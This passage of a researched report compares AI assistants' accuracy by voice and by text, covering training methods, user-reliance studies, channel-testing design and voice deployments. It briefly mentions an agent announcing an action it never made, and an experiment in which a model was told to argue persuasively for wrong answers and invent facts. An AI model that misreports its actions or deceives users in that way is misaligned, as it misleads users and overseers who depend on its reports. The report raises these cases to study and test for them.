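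### Training speech to follow text

If similar representations make answers more consistent, rewarding similarity during training should narrow the gap. Wang, Lu and colleagues tried this for speech in *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026), using a method called TARS. TARS uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

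For each question, the model produced four answers from text and four from synthetic speech. Every answer could earn a reward for being correct and following the required format. Answers to speech could earn two more rewards for resembling a correct answer to the typed version, one for similar internal representations while producing the answer and one for similar meaning in the finished reply. Wang and colleagues trained the models on 9,953 questions and tested them on two multiple-choice tests, one on academic subjects and one on elementary science. The table gives average accuracy.

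| Model | Speech before | Speech after | Text before | Text after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 71.3% | 76.8% | 76.2% | 78.6% | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Phi-4-MM | 63.2% | 79.8% | 78.4% | 83.8% | 15.2 | 4.0 |

Both models improved on typed and spoken input, and the gap between the two shrank by roughly two-thirds or more. Wang and colleagues say that Phi-4-MM recovered 100.45% of its reasoning ability. They calculated this by dividing its spoken accuracy after training by the typed accuracy of the text model it was built from. Phi-4-MM's own typed accuracy also improved with training, so its spoken accuracy was still four points lower than its typed accuracy.

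Much of the gain in speech came from training on text alone. In a comparison with slightly different scoring, training Phi-4-MM only on typed questions raised its accuracy on spoken questions from 63.2% to 76.9%, while TARS raised it to 79.6%. The two trained versions scored almost the same on text, so the extra gain from TARS narrowed the remaining gap between text and speech from about 7 points to 4.

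The reward for similar representations is close to the experiment that van Sprang and colleagues proposed, but uses speech instead of images. Compared with rewarding only correct, well-formatted answers, it raised Phi-4-MM's spoken accuracy from 73.2% to 75.8% but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's from 77.1% to 76.5%. The drop could easily be chance, since one of the two test sets has only 455 questions, but there was no sign of an improvement. Rewarding similar meaning in the reply helped both models. Rewarding similar representations may therefore help in some cases, but it is less dependable than rewarding the answer itself.

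### Giving the model a transcript and a voice

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, changed what the language model receives. Their system, TextPro-SLM, transcribes the speech and gives the model the words as ordinary text tokens, along with one vector that summarises how they sounded. The design is close to a cascade, but the vector preserves some of the delivery that a transcript loses.

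To make that vector informative, they trained the speech recogniser to transcribe recordings and to supply enough detail for another network to reconstruct the sound. They then trained the language model to match the original text model's replies to the same transcripts, and to recognise traits such as emotion and age. The larger version correctly identified emotions 60.5% of the time and accents 45.1% of the time, so it retained some information about the voice but was far from reliable.

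Averaged over six sets of questions, the original text model scored about 83.2% with typed questions. An ordinary cascade using the same text model scored 78.9% with speech, and TextPro-SLM scored 82.5%, which left a gap of 0.7 points. That average includes one set on which TextPro-SLM beat the text model by 1.6 points and another on which it trailed by 4.2. The gap was wider on harder mathematics:

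| Task | Original text model, typed | TextPro-SLM, spoken | Qwen2.5-Omni, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 82.1% | 81.4% | 74.3% |
| High school maths | 81.3% | 77.8% | 62.6% |
| College maths | 80.4% | 69.6% | 47.8% |

TextPro-SLM was much better than Qwen2.5-Omni at every level, but its gap grew from less than a point to about 11. The bookkeeper could reasonably find this encouraging for simple questions and still distrust a long spoken calculation.

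Cui and colleagues calculate these gaps against the original text model, which had none of the new training. TextPro-SLM might also have become better at typed questions through that training, as Wang and colleagues' models did. If so, its own gap between typed and spoken questions would be larger than 0.7 points.

### Other tasks and other voices

Training can tune a model to the quirks of a particular test or synthetic voice. Wang and colleagues checked for this with SD-QA, a set of open-ended questions spoken by real people with various accents. Training raised Phi-4-MM's accuracy from 39.4% to 42.0% with speech and from 41.8% to 44.3% with text. The improvement carried over to real voices, but the gap between speech and text stayed at 2.35 points.

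The same training did not damage the model's ability to interpret how words are spoken. Its accuracy on a separate test of skills such as interpreting tone went from 56.7% to 57.4%. Prompting the model to reason step by step instead lowered its score to 51.5%, although the same kind of prompt had helped with spoken exam questions.

Training can help much more on some recordings than on others. It cut the share of words that TextPro-SLM's recogniser got wrong from 4.4% to 2.0% on LibriSpeech, the collection that supplied most of its training data, but only from 13.7% to 12.9% on GigaSpeech, a different collection. Cui and colleagues also kept every spoken test input under 30 seconds. These results support using the methods to build better voice assistants, but they don't justify assuming that a trained assistant will understand a long, rambling question asked in a moving car.

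### Using internal evidence to decide

Evidence that a model processes speech and text in the same way internally could help to extend a test result to new questions. TextPro-SLM's design provides some evidence of this, because its language model receives words as text whether the user speaks or types. A high similarity score between speech and text representations is much weaker evidence, because Qwen2.5-Omni still answered differently in speech and text after its representations of them had become similar.

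Internal measurements could also help find failures that are rare in tests. A developer might see only a handful of missed refusals in thousands of harmless and harmful images. If the model's refusal signal barely separated the two groups, the developer would have a reason to test images much more heavily before relying on the low failure count. Internal measurements could also guide repairs. It makes sense to start with how the model takes in speech if its internal representations of speech and text never become similar, and with the later layers if they become similar but then lead to different answers.

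Before any such measurement could inform a decision about reliance, researchers would need to use it to predict which tasks or voices will cause trouble, then check those predictions against behaviour on questions and models they had not used to develop it. None of these studies has yet produced a measurement that could replace asking the assistant the questions aloud. The bookkeeper couldn't take such a measurement anyway if her assistant runs on a closed model, and a developer who can would have to repeat it whenever the model changes.

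## How people decide to rely on a spoken or written answer

The bookkeeper can't see how her assistant arrives at an answer, so when it speaks to her in the car, she has to decide whether to act on what she hears. If it is less accurate by voice, she could partly compensate by doubting spoken answers more than written ones, but she would first have to notice the difference in accuracy.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

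Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measure both as rates. They count only cases where a person's first judgement differed from the AI's advice, since someone who already agreed didn't need to rely on it:

Over-reliance = (wrong advice the person switched to) ÷ (all wrong advice)

Under-reliance = (right advice the person did not switch to) ÷ (all right advice)

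Suppose a bookkeeper uses an assistant that answers 80 of 100 typed questions correctly but only 60 of 100 spoken ones. She often asks questions she has no answer to herself, so this invented example counts every question, including those. She accepts 90% of the correct typed answers and 60% of the wrong ones. She could treat spoken answers the same way or be more cautious with them.

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
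|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 72 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 10% |
| Spoken, same habits | 54 | 6 | 24 | 16 | 60% | 10% |
| Spoken, more cautious | 42 | 18 | 12 | 28 | 30% | 30% |

If a user keeps the same habits when she moves from typing to voice, she still accepts the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong ones, but the number of wrong answers she accepts doubles. They make up 31% of everything she accepts by voice, compared with 14% in typing. Being more cautious halves the number of wrong answers she accepts, but she also rejects 18 right ones. To reduce both kinds of error, she has to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which usually means checking them.

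Most experiments that compare speech with text ask people how accurate or trustworthy the answers seem, and don't measure how often people accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Such ratings are still related to behaviour. Srinivasan and Thomason had doctors diagnose patients with an AI's help and rate their trust in it after each case. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. However, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis after every case, whereas people who use an assistant seldom learn the correct answer.

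### The same answer, heard or read

Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, showed 2,165 American adults the same written answers to 20 questions about topics such as medication, travel and cooking. About half also heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud, and this group rated the answers slightly more accurate. If the researchers coded the two conditions in the usual way, their estimates imply that a typical participant would rate a typical answer "completely accurate" about 38% of the time with the voice and 33% without it.

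The evidence for this effect is weaker than it looks. The effect's published standard error is 0.004, while two other ratings by the same participants have standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. People vary a lot in how generously they rate, so an error of about 0.035 would be more plausible here too. With that error, the effect would still be statistically significant, but with a p-value of around 0.01 instead of far below 0.001.

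The voice had no detectable effect on how trustworthy participants found the system overall, or on whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere. The intention to check was the experiment's closest measure of reliance, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that the voice lowered the odds of a stronger intention to check by about 20%.

Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the same two presentations among 1,530 adults in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*. Adding speech again raised perceived accuracy, and according to Google Research's summary, this effect did not differ between generations. In both studies, though, all participants could read the answers. The results therefore show the effect of adding a voice to text, whereas the bookkeeper in the car has only the voice.

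A much smaller study did replace the text. In *Trust by Interface* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 16 people asked the same GPT-4 model health questions through a chat page, a smart speaker and a homemade robot. They trusted information from the chat page slightly more than from the speaker, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.63). The abstract reports higher trust in text than in both other interfaces, but the data support this only for the robot. With 16 people, the study also can't show that people trust text and speech equally.

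In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl and colleagues (2024) report two experiments with 1,222 participants. They came closer to measuring over-reliance because some of the information they presented was partly inaccurate. Bayer (2024), in *Simulated Wikipedia seen as less credible than ChatGPT and Alexa in experiment*, explains that people found identical text less credible as a Wikipedia article than as the output of a chatbot or voice assistant. Inaccuracies were also harder to detect in the conversational versions.

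So the main contrast was between a static page and a conversation, whether with a voice assistant or a text chatbot. *Participants rated the same text presented in Wikipedia lower than in ChatGPT*, a summary of the study, reports that participants' general opinions were different: they rated online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy source, with no significant difference between voice and chat. Those opinions would not have predicted the result. However, Anderl and colleagues' participants watched or listened to someone else's exchange, and they might judge answers to their own questions differently.

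In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Daily use averaged 4.4 minutes for text, 5.6 for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the expressive one. At the same amount of use, voice users ended up less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users, by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale.

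Emotional dependence is distress at being without the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Someone can have neither and still believe every answer she hears, so the result is not evidence about over-reliance. The study also shows how common the bookkeeper's situation was in 2025. Nearly half the participants already typed to ChatGPT at least a few times a week, but about 70% had never used its voice mode.

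### Learning from an assistant's errors

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how people responded to an assistant's advice. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, many about physics, then discussed five of them with a language model in a typed chat. In one experiment, with 420 students, the model argued either for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. In half of the conditions, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

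The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The share of students it persuaded therefore directly measures over-reliance. Some students received a single line naming an answer instead of a conversation.

| Form of advice | Persuaded after four right answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
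| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

When students received feedback, four wrong answers were enough to make most of them resist the fifth. Without feedback, the effect was about the same whether the earlier answers had been all right or all wrong, since the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance.

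The students without feedback did notice some errors. In the first four conversations, when the model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But they treated each error as a problem with that answer and went on relying on the model as before. In an earlier experiment without feedback, participants accepted the final answer 89% of the time from a model that had been wrong all four times before, and 90% of the time from one that had been right every time. But in a survey afterwards, they said the first model was wrong more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale).

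Trust in the model started high and fell when people saw errors, although Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and gain trust as the model proved reliable. A good record still mattered when participants could see it. In the last experiment, a model that had been right four times out of four persuaded 90% of people on the final question, while one that had been right twice persuaded 55%. A perfect record made little difference for human advisers, who persuaded 51% of people with one and 45% without.

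These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts. An ordinary assistant can be fluent and wrong, but it usually hasn't been told to defend a particular answer. Five short conversations about puzzles also give people little time to learn.

All the conversations were typed, so the experiments don't test whether an assistant's record in one channel affects how much people rely on it in another. They do suggest how the bookkeeper could go wrong. She learned when to doubt typed answers by comparing each one with the official guidance, the kind of feedback that worked in these experiments. She gets no such feedback in the car. If the assistant is worse by voice, she will probably keep accepting its answers at the rate she learned from typing, and its good record on typed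 answers could make her more willing to believe a bad spoken one.

Some spoken errors are easy to notice. If the assistant mishears "VAT" and starts talking about something else, the user will notice at once. If it hears her correctly but reasons badly, the answer may sound fine. She could therefore conclude that the voice mode has trouble hearing and miss that it also has trouble reasoning. This is an inference from how voice products fail, and nobody seems to have tested it on users.

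No study found so far has measured how often people accept one assistant's answers in two channels that differ in accuracy. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by making an assistant right 90% of the time in text and 60% in speech for half the participants, reversing the two for the other half, and giving only some of them feedback. People who adjusted to each channel would accept fewer answers in the less accurate one, while people who formed one opinion of the whole assistant would accept about as many in both.

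### A warm manner

A voice might also affect reliance by making the assistant seem friendlier, even though friendliness is not evidence that a tax answer is right. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found, across more than 2,000 interactions, that both warmth and competence predicted how much people said they trusted a model.

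In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether a chatbot's warmth changes people's behaviour. They asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, and showed each person answers from either a warm or a neutral chatbot. Three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

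Whether people checked a chatbot's answers depended mostly on what they already thought of chatbots. Some checked every answer and others checked none. The chatbot's warmth didn't affect checking, but it made people more likely to agree when the chatbot was wrong. People who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not. Participants earned 10p per question answered, so they had little reason to search for long. Someone with a client's tax bill at stake might check more.

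Users can too easily believe advice given in a style they like. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, gave 61 community health workers in rural India the same content in four styles. The workers liked stories from fellow health workers best, and often trusted even incorrect advice in that style. They liked the formal voice of the health department least, but it made them more likely to pause and cross-check.

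All of this evidence on behaviour comes from written chatbots, and spoken assistants are not necessarily warmer. In Fang and colleagues' study, an automated classifier detected empathy in 47% of ChatGPT's text replies, 43% of its replies in the expressive voice and 29% of those in the neutral voice. The classifier analysed only the words, so a kind tone of voice could make up some of the difference. Jones and colleagues and Yazan and colleagues each used only one channel, so neither study tested whether trust carries over from typing to speech.

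### Why checking is harder by ear

People reading an answer can go back to a figure or compare two sentences that seem to conflict, while people listening to one have to remember it. Several of the people Sun and colleagues interviewed about health information made this point. One liked text because "I can see and go back to and refer to the information". Another said that listening left her free to do other things, which distracted her. These comments are direct evidence of what users find difficult, but they come from very few people and don't measure how many errors those people missed.

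Anderl and colleagues' results fit the idea that a fixed page makes errors easier to find. They also found the same weakness with chatbot text that appeared gradually, so the lack of a written record can't be the whole explanation. I would guess that listening is worse than reading a chat for finding errors in an answer with several dates or amounts.

Sources are probably also harder to check in a spoken answer. A written answer can link to the official guidance, which the bookkeeper can open in a second. A spoken answer could name the guidance, but reading out a web address would be tedious, and she couldn't open it while driving anyway. Voice assistants may seldom name their sources, but this is an inference from these practical difficulties, as no study found so far has counted how often they do.

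Live conversation also puts pressure on the user to reply, but the evidence that this increases over-reliance is indirect. Srinivasan and Thomason found that when people's trust was high, forcing them to pause before deciding reduced over-reliance. Their participants read the advice on a screen, so the result shows only that time to think helps, and a listener could in principle take as long as she liked to think.

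Fang and colleagues suggest that voice users may not have time to work out what to say, because the assistant can interrupt them. They offer this as a possible reason why 14% of replies in the expressive voice ignored the user's boundaries, compared with 3% of text replies. They did not test this explanation, or whether people who are interrupted accept more wrong answers.

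## Testing each channel and deciding what to deploy

Users often can't tell that an assistant is less accurate by voice, so the company offering the voice mode needs to find out before users rely on it. Suppose the maker of the bookkeeper's accounting software already has a typed assistant and now wants it to accept speech and photographs.

### What an error would cost

The company should start by writing down what people will use the assistant for and how a mistake would affect them. If the assistant gives a wrong filing deadline, the bookkeeper's client may have to pay a fine. If it records one digit of an account number incorrectly, a payment may go to a stranger. If it gives a muddled answer about where to find a menu, the bookkeeper loses a few seconds.

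These costs determine the equivalence margin for each task. If users ask 10,000 questions a month by voice, a gap of 5 percentage points means 500 more wrong answers a month than if they had typed. The company might accept that for answers people check anyway, but not for payments. It has to choose the margin before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose one the assistant meets.

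Each channel also needs a minimum accuracy, because an assistant that is right 60% of the time in both text and speech can pass an equivalence test and still be useless for deadlines.

### Building the test items

Requests that users have typed make better test items than invented ones, which tend to be too neat. The company should get permission to use them, sample them by task, and add extra examples of rare tasks where errors have serious consequences.

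Typed requests need some rewriting before anyone can read them aloud, such as turning lists and symbols into words. People should then check that each script still means the same as the typed request, as they did for Chiba and colleagues' study. Since new wording can change the results, the company should test the original text, the script as text, and the script as speech. Comparing the typed script with the spoken one isolates the effect of speech.

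The company can also start with spoken questions. Volunteers ask them in their own words, and someone transcribes them exactly, including the false starts. Each spoken question then has a typed version to compare it with.

Test speakers should resemble the assistant's users, including in accent, age and speech impairments. A stable average across recordings can hide failures for some speakers. Chiba and colleagues collected five recordings for each of their desktop tasks from a pool of 98 people. The agent's average score varied little between the five sets of recordings, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.7 points. But each set mixed many speakers, so the agent could have failed one person repeatedly without much effect on the average.

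Testers can mix the clean recordings with background noise from a car, kitchen or office. For images, they can type out the contents of an invoice and photograph the invoice in good light, in poor light, at an angle and with a crease across the total.

### Keeping the system fixed

The company also needs to record the model version, reasoning effort, instructions, tools and safety filters, because any of these can change the results. For example, a test on a paid ChatGPT account doesn't cover the smaller voice model that OpenAI gives free users. LiveKit, which makes software for building voice agents, notes that GPT-Live's voice model and the model behind it take separate instructions, so a developer can't reuse an older agent's instructions unchanged.

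Changing even one word in a model's instructions can affect its behaviour. OpenAI reports in its guide to writing instructions for realtime models that replacing "inaudible" with "unintelligible" improved how a model handled noisy input.

If the voice product uses a different model from the text product, the company should compare the two products as users will use them. If voice does worse, the company can then run the typed and spoken test items through a single model to find out whether speech is the cause.

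Each item should go through each channel at least three times. The repeated runs show how much the assistant's answers to the same item vary within a channel, and averaging the results makes the comparison between channels more precise.

### Scoring the replies

The company needs separate scores for accuracy, cross-channel agreement, refusals and actions. It should decide what counts as a correct reply before any model answers, as Salimi and colleagues did for IHBench. They also had a second AI judge, from a different company, rescore all the replies. The two judges ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.99 for task fulfilment and 0.95 for recovery quality. They agreed less closely on individual replies (kappas of 0.75 and 0.70). An AI judge can therefore be reliable enough to rank models but not to compare two channels reply by reply, unless people check a sample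 of its verdicts.

Refusal tests need both harmful and harmless requests, and a check that the assistant understood them. Chiba and colleagues excluded safety tasks from one analysis because a voice interface that loses the dangerous part of an instruction can raise the agent's safety score.

To score actions, testers should check the records the assistant was supposed to change, since an agent can announce a change it never made. OpenAI advises developers to instruct voice agents to report an action as complete only after the software confirms it. Testers can check whether an agent follows this instruction by making some actions fail on purpose.

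### An invented example with 500 questions

All numbers in this example are invented. The company tests 500 matched questions, each read aloud by a different person, and sets a margin of 5 points in advance.

| | Right when spoken | Wrong when spoken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when typed | 380 | 45 | 425 |
| Wrong when typed | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Total | 395 | 105 | 500 |

The assistant answers 85% of the questions correctly when they are typed and 79% when they are spoken, a gap of 6 points. If b questions are right only in text, c are right only in speech, and n is the total, the standard error of the gap is:

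SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Here the standard error is √(60 − 900 ÷ 500) ÷ 500, or about 1.5 points. A 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the measured gap, from about 3.5 to 8.5 points. Speech is clearly worse than text, and the company has not shown that the channels are equivalent within 5 points. It also hasn't shown that the gap is larger than 5 points, because a true gap of 4 would fit the data too. Testing more questions would narrow the interval, but if the true gap is close to 6 points, it would only show more clearly that the channels are not equivalent within 5.

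Rerunning questions in the same channel helps to estimate how many of the 60 questions that the assistant got right in only one channel are due to random variation. Suppose that 5% of answers in text and 7% in speech change from right to wrong, or back, on a rerun. The average is 6%, so about half of the 12% that changed between channels would have changed anyway. But random changes should add about as many questions to the 45 that were right only in one channel as to the 15 that were right only in the other, so they are a poor explanation for the 6-point gap.

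Now suppose that 50 of the speakers share a regional accent, and that the company reports their results separately:

| Speakers | Right only when typed | Right only when spoken | Gap in points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 45 | 15 | 6.0 | 3.5 to 8.5 |
| 50 with the accent | 16 | 1 | 30.0 | 18 to 42 |
| Other 450 | 29 | 14 | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 |

A tenth of the speakers account for half the overall gap. The voice mode is barely usable for them, but it nearly meets the margin for everyone else.

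An assistant can pass the overall test while failing this group. Suppose that after an update, it answers 31 questions correctly only in text and 21 only in speech. The gap is 2 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 4.4, which is within the margin. But if the 50 speakers account for 11 of the 31 and 1 of the 21, they still have a gap of 20 points, and the other 450 have none.

Fifty recordings are enough to detect a gap of 20 or 30 points, but too few to show that a group has no important gap. If the assistant answered 12% of the group's questions correctly in only one channel, the interval would extend about 8 points either way even if the measured gap were zero. To have an 80% chance of showing that the channels are within 5 points of each other when there is no true gap, the company would need about 410 recorded questions from that group. These should come from many people, because 410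 recordings of four speakers mostly show how the assistant handles those four.

### Testing again after updates

A newer model can be better at the main task but worse at something else that callers notice. In IHBench, Gemini 2.5 models carried on correctly after a caller's "mm-hm" 62–68% of the time, while the newer Gemini 3 and 3.1 models did so only 13–32% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash still scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on task fulfilment (63.2% against 58.6%, both with reasoning), so a company that measured only completed tasks would have seen an improvement and missed the new fault.

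OpenAI advises developers who move to a new realtime model to compare representative conversations from before and after the change and check whether anything has got worse. This also makes sense when the voice stays the same but the text model behind it changes. Repeating the full test after every small edit would be expensive, so the company deploying the assistant could test minor changes on about a hundred items where errors would do the most harm, and run the full set when a model changes. A hundred items are enough to reveal a serious new fault, but too few to detect a gap of a few points.

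### Can disagreement warn of an error?

The company could also compare channels during live use by sending a transcript of each spoken question to the text model in the background and flagging any difference between the two answers. If the answers to a factual question differ, at least one is wrong, but agreement is reassuring only if the two channels seldom make the same mistake.

The table compares the invented test with one that has the same accuracy in each channel but errors that are unrelated between channels. Both columns show the worst case, in which the assistant gives the same wrong answer whenever it is wrong in both channels.

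| | Invented test | Unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both channels | 380 | 336 |
| Right only when typed | 45 | 89 |
| Right only when spoken | 15 | 59 |
| Wrong in both channels | 60 | 16 |
| Spoken errors flagged | 45 of 105 | 89 of 105 |
| Spoken answers right when the channels agree | 86% | 95% |

In the invented test, the comparison misses more than half of the spoken errors. If the errors were unrelated, it would catch most of them, but it would also flag 59 correct spoken answers instead of 15.

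Channels that share a language model probably share many of its mistakes, as Ultravox and its matching cascade did in Billa's news task. Comparing their answers would have revealed almost none of those mistakes. Checking one company's voice model against another company's text model might work better, though a weak second model would cause many false alarms.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this warning signal for typed and spoken questions, but results from van Sprang and colleagues make it possible to calculate how well it would have worked for text and images. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, GPT-5-mini was right about 94% of the time when it gave the same answer in all three forms, compared with 89.3% for all its typed answers. But checking for disagreement would have missed nearly half of its typed mistakes, and the typed answer was correct for more than half of the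 questions flagged.

The signal worked differently on the equation puzzles, where wrong answers seldom match by chance. Whenever Qwen-2.5 (7B) gave the same answer in all three forms, it was right. Checking for disagreement would have caught all 78 of its typed mistakes, but would also have flagged 35 of its 72 correct typed answers.

Asking the question twice in the same channel might also have produced some of these warnings, but REST had no repeat runs to compare. Before paying for a second channel as a check, the company should compare it with asking twice in the same channel.

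A warning also doesn't show which answer is right. If the company always used the typed answer when the two differed, accuracy would be 85%, the same as if it had used only the text model's answer to every transcript. Comparing the answers helps only if a disagreement leads to a further step, such as looking up the rule or asking a person.

A mismatch between a speaker's words and tone is another warning sign, and checking for it takes only one recording. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* proposes treating a model's judgement of emotion with more caution when the mismatch score is high. Higher mismatch was still linked to more errors after controlling for which emotion was correct. But the score is a weak guide to whether a single judgement is wrong. For a model that is wrong 40% of the time, a one-standard-deviation increase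 in mismatch would raise the error rate to about 43–45%, based on the increase in odds of error for GPT-audio.

### Turning results into safeguards

The company can approve the assistant for some combinations of task and channel but not others. It might allow spoken questions about deadlines, allow photographs of printed invoices but not handwritten ones, and require the user to confirm payments on a screen.

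When a caller has no screen, the assistant can read critical details back. OpenAI recommends that voice agents collect one detail at a time and read numbers back digit by digit, because callers can miss an error in a number read as a whole. After a correction, the agent should repeat the entire number. Before a payment, it should confirm the amount, who or what the payment is for, and what will happen. OpenAI also warns against telling an agent to confirm everything, since this makes it ask permission for harmless tasks like checking an order.

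Having the assistant read details back catches mishearing but not bad reasoning. If it hears £1,450 correctly and then applies the wrong VAT rate, repeating the £1,450 won't reveal the mistake. Testers should also check that the number the assistant says aloud matches the number it stores.

A written log may not show how the voice model interpreted the audio. OpenAI says that errors and inconsistencies are common when developers use a separate model to transcribe calls, and describes how to have the voice model transcribe the audio itself. This means running the model again with different instructions, so the transcript could still differ from how the model interpreted the audio when it replied. Someone investigating a disputed payment would need the recording.

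A voice assistant can pass hard questions to a slower model. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) suggests pairing the voice model with Luna for high-volume work like scheduling, and with Astra for complex problems. The slower model will only help if the voice model identifies hard questions and passes them on accurately. Testers should therefore include hard questions that sound simple, such as a short one about an expense that spans two tax years, and count how often the voice model answers them itself.

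Staff can handle questions the assistant can't, but their time is limited. If the company referred every question on which the two channels disagreed, then at the rates in the invented test, 10,000 spoken questions a month would produce about 1,200 referrals. The spoken answer would be wrong in about 900 of these and right in the other 300. Another 1,200 wrong answers would reach users without a warning, because both channels gave the same wrong answer. The company might do better to refer questions according to their topic and how serious an error would be, using disagreement only as an extra reason.

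Users also need to know about differences the company has found. A warning such as "check account numbers on screen, because voice mode gets about one in thirty wrong" would help the bookkeeper decide which answers to check, while "voice mode may make mistakes" is too vague to act on. The company can base the figure on its own tests.

All of these safeguards take time, and some cost money. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live-1's voice, not including the model behind it. Taking ten seconds to read back an account number would add less than one cent to the voice charge, so callers' patience is probably the more important limit. Referring a caller to a person costs far more, and the caller may have to wait in a queue.

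### People who can't switch channel

Telling someone to type instead doesn't help if she can't see the screen, can't use a keyboard or has trouble reading. The bookkeeper can't type while she drives either, though she can wait until she has parked. A deaf user or someone with a severe speech impairment may depend on text as heavily as others do on speech.

If the company withdraws voice from a task because it is less accurate than typing, people who depend on voice lose the service. For them, the relevant comparison is with whatever they would use instead, which might be a phone queue, a relative or nothing. A voice mode that is 79% accurate could be better than that alternative even though it fails a 5-point test against typing. The gap still matters because some customers get a worse service than others for the same price.

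I think the company should keep voice available wherever it is accurate enough for the task, and work harder to make it safer. It could give spoken questions more reasoning time, let callers ask for a person without going through several menus, and accept spoken confirmation where other users would tap a button. Safeguards also need testing in each channel, because some users can't see an on-screen transcript or hear a spoken warning.

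Some products also make it hard to combine channels. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* documentation lists text and audio as inputs but not images or video. A blind person who wants to photograph a letter and ask about it aloud would therefore need a different model or a separate step that reads the letter first. If that step uses another model, testers have to include that model's mistakes in the score.

People who speak slowly or pause often can have trouble with voice systems that interrupt. OpenAI reports that Speak, a language-learning company, found almost 80% fewer interruptions with GPT-Live-1 than with earlier systems that waited for a turn to end. This sounds promising for people who need more time, but Speak's users were language learners, who pause differently from people who stammer. Tests with people who have speech impairments would be needed to find out whether they are also interrupted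 less.

### A patient phone line

In OpenAI's announcement, Tony Stoyanov, a co-founder of a company that handles patients' calls, says that GPT-Live-1 simplified the company's code by 80% and removed 23,000 lines. He adds that it made natural conversations with patients possible and freed his team to improve the service, from booking appointments to navigating care. These benefits for the developers, reported in a statement that OpenAI chose to publish, don't show how often patients got the right appointment or advice.

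Booking and navigating care need separate tests because their errors have different consequences. If the agent books Tuesday instead of Thursday, the patient will usually catch the mistake when the agent reads back the date, and a text message gives them another chance. For booking, the company could compare spoken requests with the same requests typed into an online form and allow a gap of a few points between the two.

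A patient who mentions chest pain while trying to book a routine check-up needs urgent help, so the company should count how often the agent fails to pass such calls to a nurse, whatever its average accuracy. If the agent makes no such mistakes in n independent test calls, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. With no failures in 300 calls, the agent could therefore still be missing about 1% of emergencies, and the company would need about 3,000 calls without a failure to lower that limit to 0.1%.

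Those calls should include patients who sound breathless or frightened while using ordinary words, since current voice agents may notice distress without acting on it. They should also include background noise, older speakers and people who describe symptoms indirectly. Until the agent passes, any caller who mentions symptoms should go to a nurse. Nurses will get some trivial calls and other callers will wait longer, but that is easier to justify than missing a heart attack.

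### Restaurant bookings and telephone support

Yelp uses GPT-Live-1 in Yelp Host, an agent that answers restaurants' phones and takes reservations and food orders. Yelp's chief technology officer, Alex Levy, says in the same announcement that the model improved turn-taking and accuracy over the company's earlier voice system, and that the agent now handles more of its calls, but he gives no figures. Yelp also compared one voice system with another, so the result doesn't show whether callers do as well as people who book online.

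An agent can finish a call and still book the wrong table, so a higher share of handled calls isn't necessarily an improvement. Yelp could check for this by comparing call recordings with the reservations the agent created. Most mistakes would be easy to fix if the agent read back the day, time and party size. But a caller ordering food may also mention a peanut allergy, which the agent should read back separately and pass to the restaurant's staff in writing.

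According to OpenAI, Deutsche Telekom is testing GPT-Realtime-Translate for customer support so that callers can speak their own language. The model understands more than 70 languages but speaks only 13, so some callers could explain their problem in their own language but not hear the reply in it. Each pair of languages needs its own test, because a translation error can change a request before anyone tries to answer it.

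If the company offers the same support by text chat, customers who can type have a good fallback when the translation fails. Customers who can't type would need an interpreter or a staff member who speaks their language, and the company should arrange that before deploying the system.

### What the law requires

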